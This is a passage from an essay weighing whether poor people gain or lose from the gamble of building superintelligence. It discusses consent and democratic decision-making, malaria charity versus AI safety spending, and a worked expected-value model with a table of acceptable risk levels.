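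Readers there raised two other objections that bear on poor people. One was that medical research might lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer. The other was that some outcomes are worse than death, because powerful people could align a superintelligence to themselves and dominate everyone else forever. One reader doubted this, arguing that owners of very capable machines would have no economic reason to enslave anyone. Others replied that some people enjoy having power over others whether or not it is profitable. Nobody can put a reliable probability on such domination, but the people with the least power now would have the most reason to fear it.

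### Who gets to decide

A surgeon has to ask the patient before operating, but Jan Kulveit, one of Bostrom's critics, objected that Bostrom's analogy gives the patient no say and leaves the decision to a planner who adds up years of life. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also thinks most people would find it absurd to risk an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000, and that telling them they were mistaken about what they want would be paternalistic.

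Consent is hard to define here. If one person's refusal could stop a project, nobody could build a dam or a railway. Häggström accepts that the medical rule of individual consent doesn't work for technologies that affect everyone. He asks for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his later essay, he suggests that companies should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

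Such a vote would give much of the decision to low- and middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. At present, a woman in Niger has no vote in the countries where the leading AI companies are based. She would face the same chance of death as the people who run those companies, but they would gain far more from success, and her benefit would be much less certain. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity.

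It isn't clear how people in poorer countries would vote on the gamble. Nigerians trust AI more than Americans do, but trusting a chatbot is very different from accepting a one in ten chance of extinction. *Democratising Risk* criticises the dominant approach to existential risk as undemocratic and unrepresentative of most people's values. Its targets are researchers who study catastrophes, many of whom want to slow AI down. If a few people in rich countries decided that the risk was too high for the poor, they would also be deciding without asking the poor.

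### Who would be least protected

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but poor people would probably suffer more from a lesser disaster. Bostrom notes that p, the probability that everyone dies, can also stand for the expected share of people who die, so a disaster certain to kill a tenth of humanity counts the same as a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The two are very different for the poor, who could make up most of that tenth.

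If an AI system attacked banks and ports, a family with savings could still buy food at several times the usual price, while a family living on $2.00 a day could not. If someone used AI to make a new disease, people far from a hospital would be less likely to get treatment. Sub-Saharan Africa took until 2025 to reverse the rise in extreme poverty caused by COVID-19, a far milder disaster. A remote village that grows its own food, however, might survive a collapse of world trade better than a large city.

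### Malaria or AI safety

Donors face a smaller version of the same choice. Members of the effective altruism movement try to spend their money and time where they will be most useful, and many have long supported malaria charities. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* argues that an aligned superintelligence would solve problems like disease, while a misaligned one could kill everyone, so more of the movement's money should go to AI safety.

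One reader answered that even if superintelligence were certain to arrive in five years and end all disease, many children would die of malaria in the meantime. Another believed that an extra dollar or hour would have no effect if spent on AI but could do some good in global health. Others doubted that superintelligence was near, and one cited forecasters who in 2022 gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2081. That forecast is now a weak reason to ignore AI because it predates most of the recent progress.

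Simple arithmetic explains why the two groups disagree. If a malaria charity can save a child's life for $5,000, it can save 200,000 children with $1 billion. Spending the same sum on AI safety would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. That sounds like a modest target, and AI safety is the better choice for people who think it achievable. But nobody can observe such a small change in the chance of extinction, whereas a charity can count mosquito nets and measure child deaths. Safety research could even increase the danger if it made companies confident enough to move faster.

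The poor have an interest in spending on both malaria prevention and AI safety, because a child who survives malaria could still die in an AI catastrophe at 15, and making AI safe in 2035 would be too late for a child who dies of malaria in 2027. Donors can also pay for malaria nets while opposing superintelligence, so the dispute over how to divide the money doesn't settle whether anyone should build it.

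### A worked example

The gamble can be simplified by considering only what it does for one poor person. Let L be what she would lose in a catastrophe and G what she would gain by escaping poverty. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, s the chance that a successful superintelligence would help her, and r the chance that she would escape poverty anyway. Building it is then worth the risk to her if:

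(1 − p) × s × (1 − r) × G > p × L

The left side is her expected gain. It is smaller when r is high, because ending poverty that would have ended anyway doesn't count as a gain from superintelligence. If k = s × (1 − r) × G / L, the condition becomes p < k / (1 + k).

Suppose escaping poverty would be worth half as much to her as the rest of her life is worth now, so that G is half of L. If s is 0.5 and r is 0.2, then k is 0.2 and she should accept a risk of up to about 17 percent. If r is 0.8 instead, the limit is about 5 percent. The next table shows the highest acceptable risk for other values of s.

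| Chance that success reaches her | Poverty has a 20 percent chance of ending anyway | Poverty has an 80 percent chance of ending anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 26 percent | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | 17 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent |

Irving's estimate of about 50 percent is far above every figure in the table. A risk of 10 percent would be acceptable only in the first two rows of the middle column, where superintelligence has a good chance of helping her and little else is likely to help.

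The result depends heavily on how bad her life is. If she were so ill or hungry that escaping poverty would be worth four times as much as the rest of her present life, the limit with s at 0.5 and r at 0.2 would rise from 17 to 62 percent. This supports Bostrom's view that people with the worst prospects can rationally accept very large risks. But the formula slightly understates what most people would lose, because someone who was likely to escape poverty anyway would lose that better future too. Adding that loss to L lowers the two main limits from 17 to 15 percent and from 5 to 3 percent.

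The chance that poverty ends anyway also depends on what people choose to do. If governments paid for the cash transfers described earlier, r would rise and the gamble would look worse, although nobody in poverty would be worse off. A government that refuses to pay for the transfers but cites poverty as a reason to build superintelligence is justifying the gamble with a problem it could have reduced.

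The risk estimate also has to cover the whole effort to build superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th.

### What the example leaves out

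Superintelligence could also help people who stayed poor, for example by curing their diseases. If these benefits added half of L and had the same 50 percent chance of reaching her, the limit in the first case would rise from 17 to 31 percent. A treatment that let her live for centuries would raise the limit much further.

Counting future generations could weaken the case for the gamble. Extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from being born, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a loss in addition to the deaths. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity could still rationally accept a risk of a few percent, far below the 97 percent in Bostrom's calculation for people alive now. But some of those future people would be born into poverty if nothing changed, and a successful superintelligence could help them too.

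The formula also doesn't distinguish between risks people choose and risks others impose on them. A doctor who performs a dangerous operation without asking the patient wrongs her, even though she may face the same odds as a patient who agreed to it. Similarly, poor people who would have refused the gamble could still object to it, even if it were good for most poor people on average.

Finally, the example compares only building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could also wait for safer methods. Suppose the risk is 15 percent now but would be 5 percent in ten years. With s at 0.5 and r at 0.2, building now is worth only 0.02 × L to her on balance. If she has 40 years left, waiting ten years is worth about 0.1 × L, or five times as much. Only someone with fewer than about 12 years left would gain more from building now.

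Companies might be unable to wait even if they wanted to, because each fears that its competitors would carry on. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. If such an effort slowed AI down, poor people would wait longer for whatever superintelligence could give them. Malaria treatment and cash transfers would let many more of them live through the delay.
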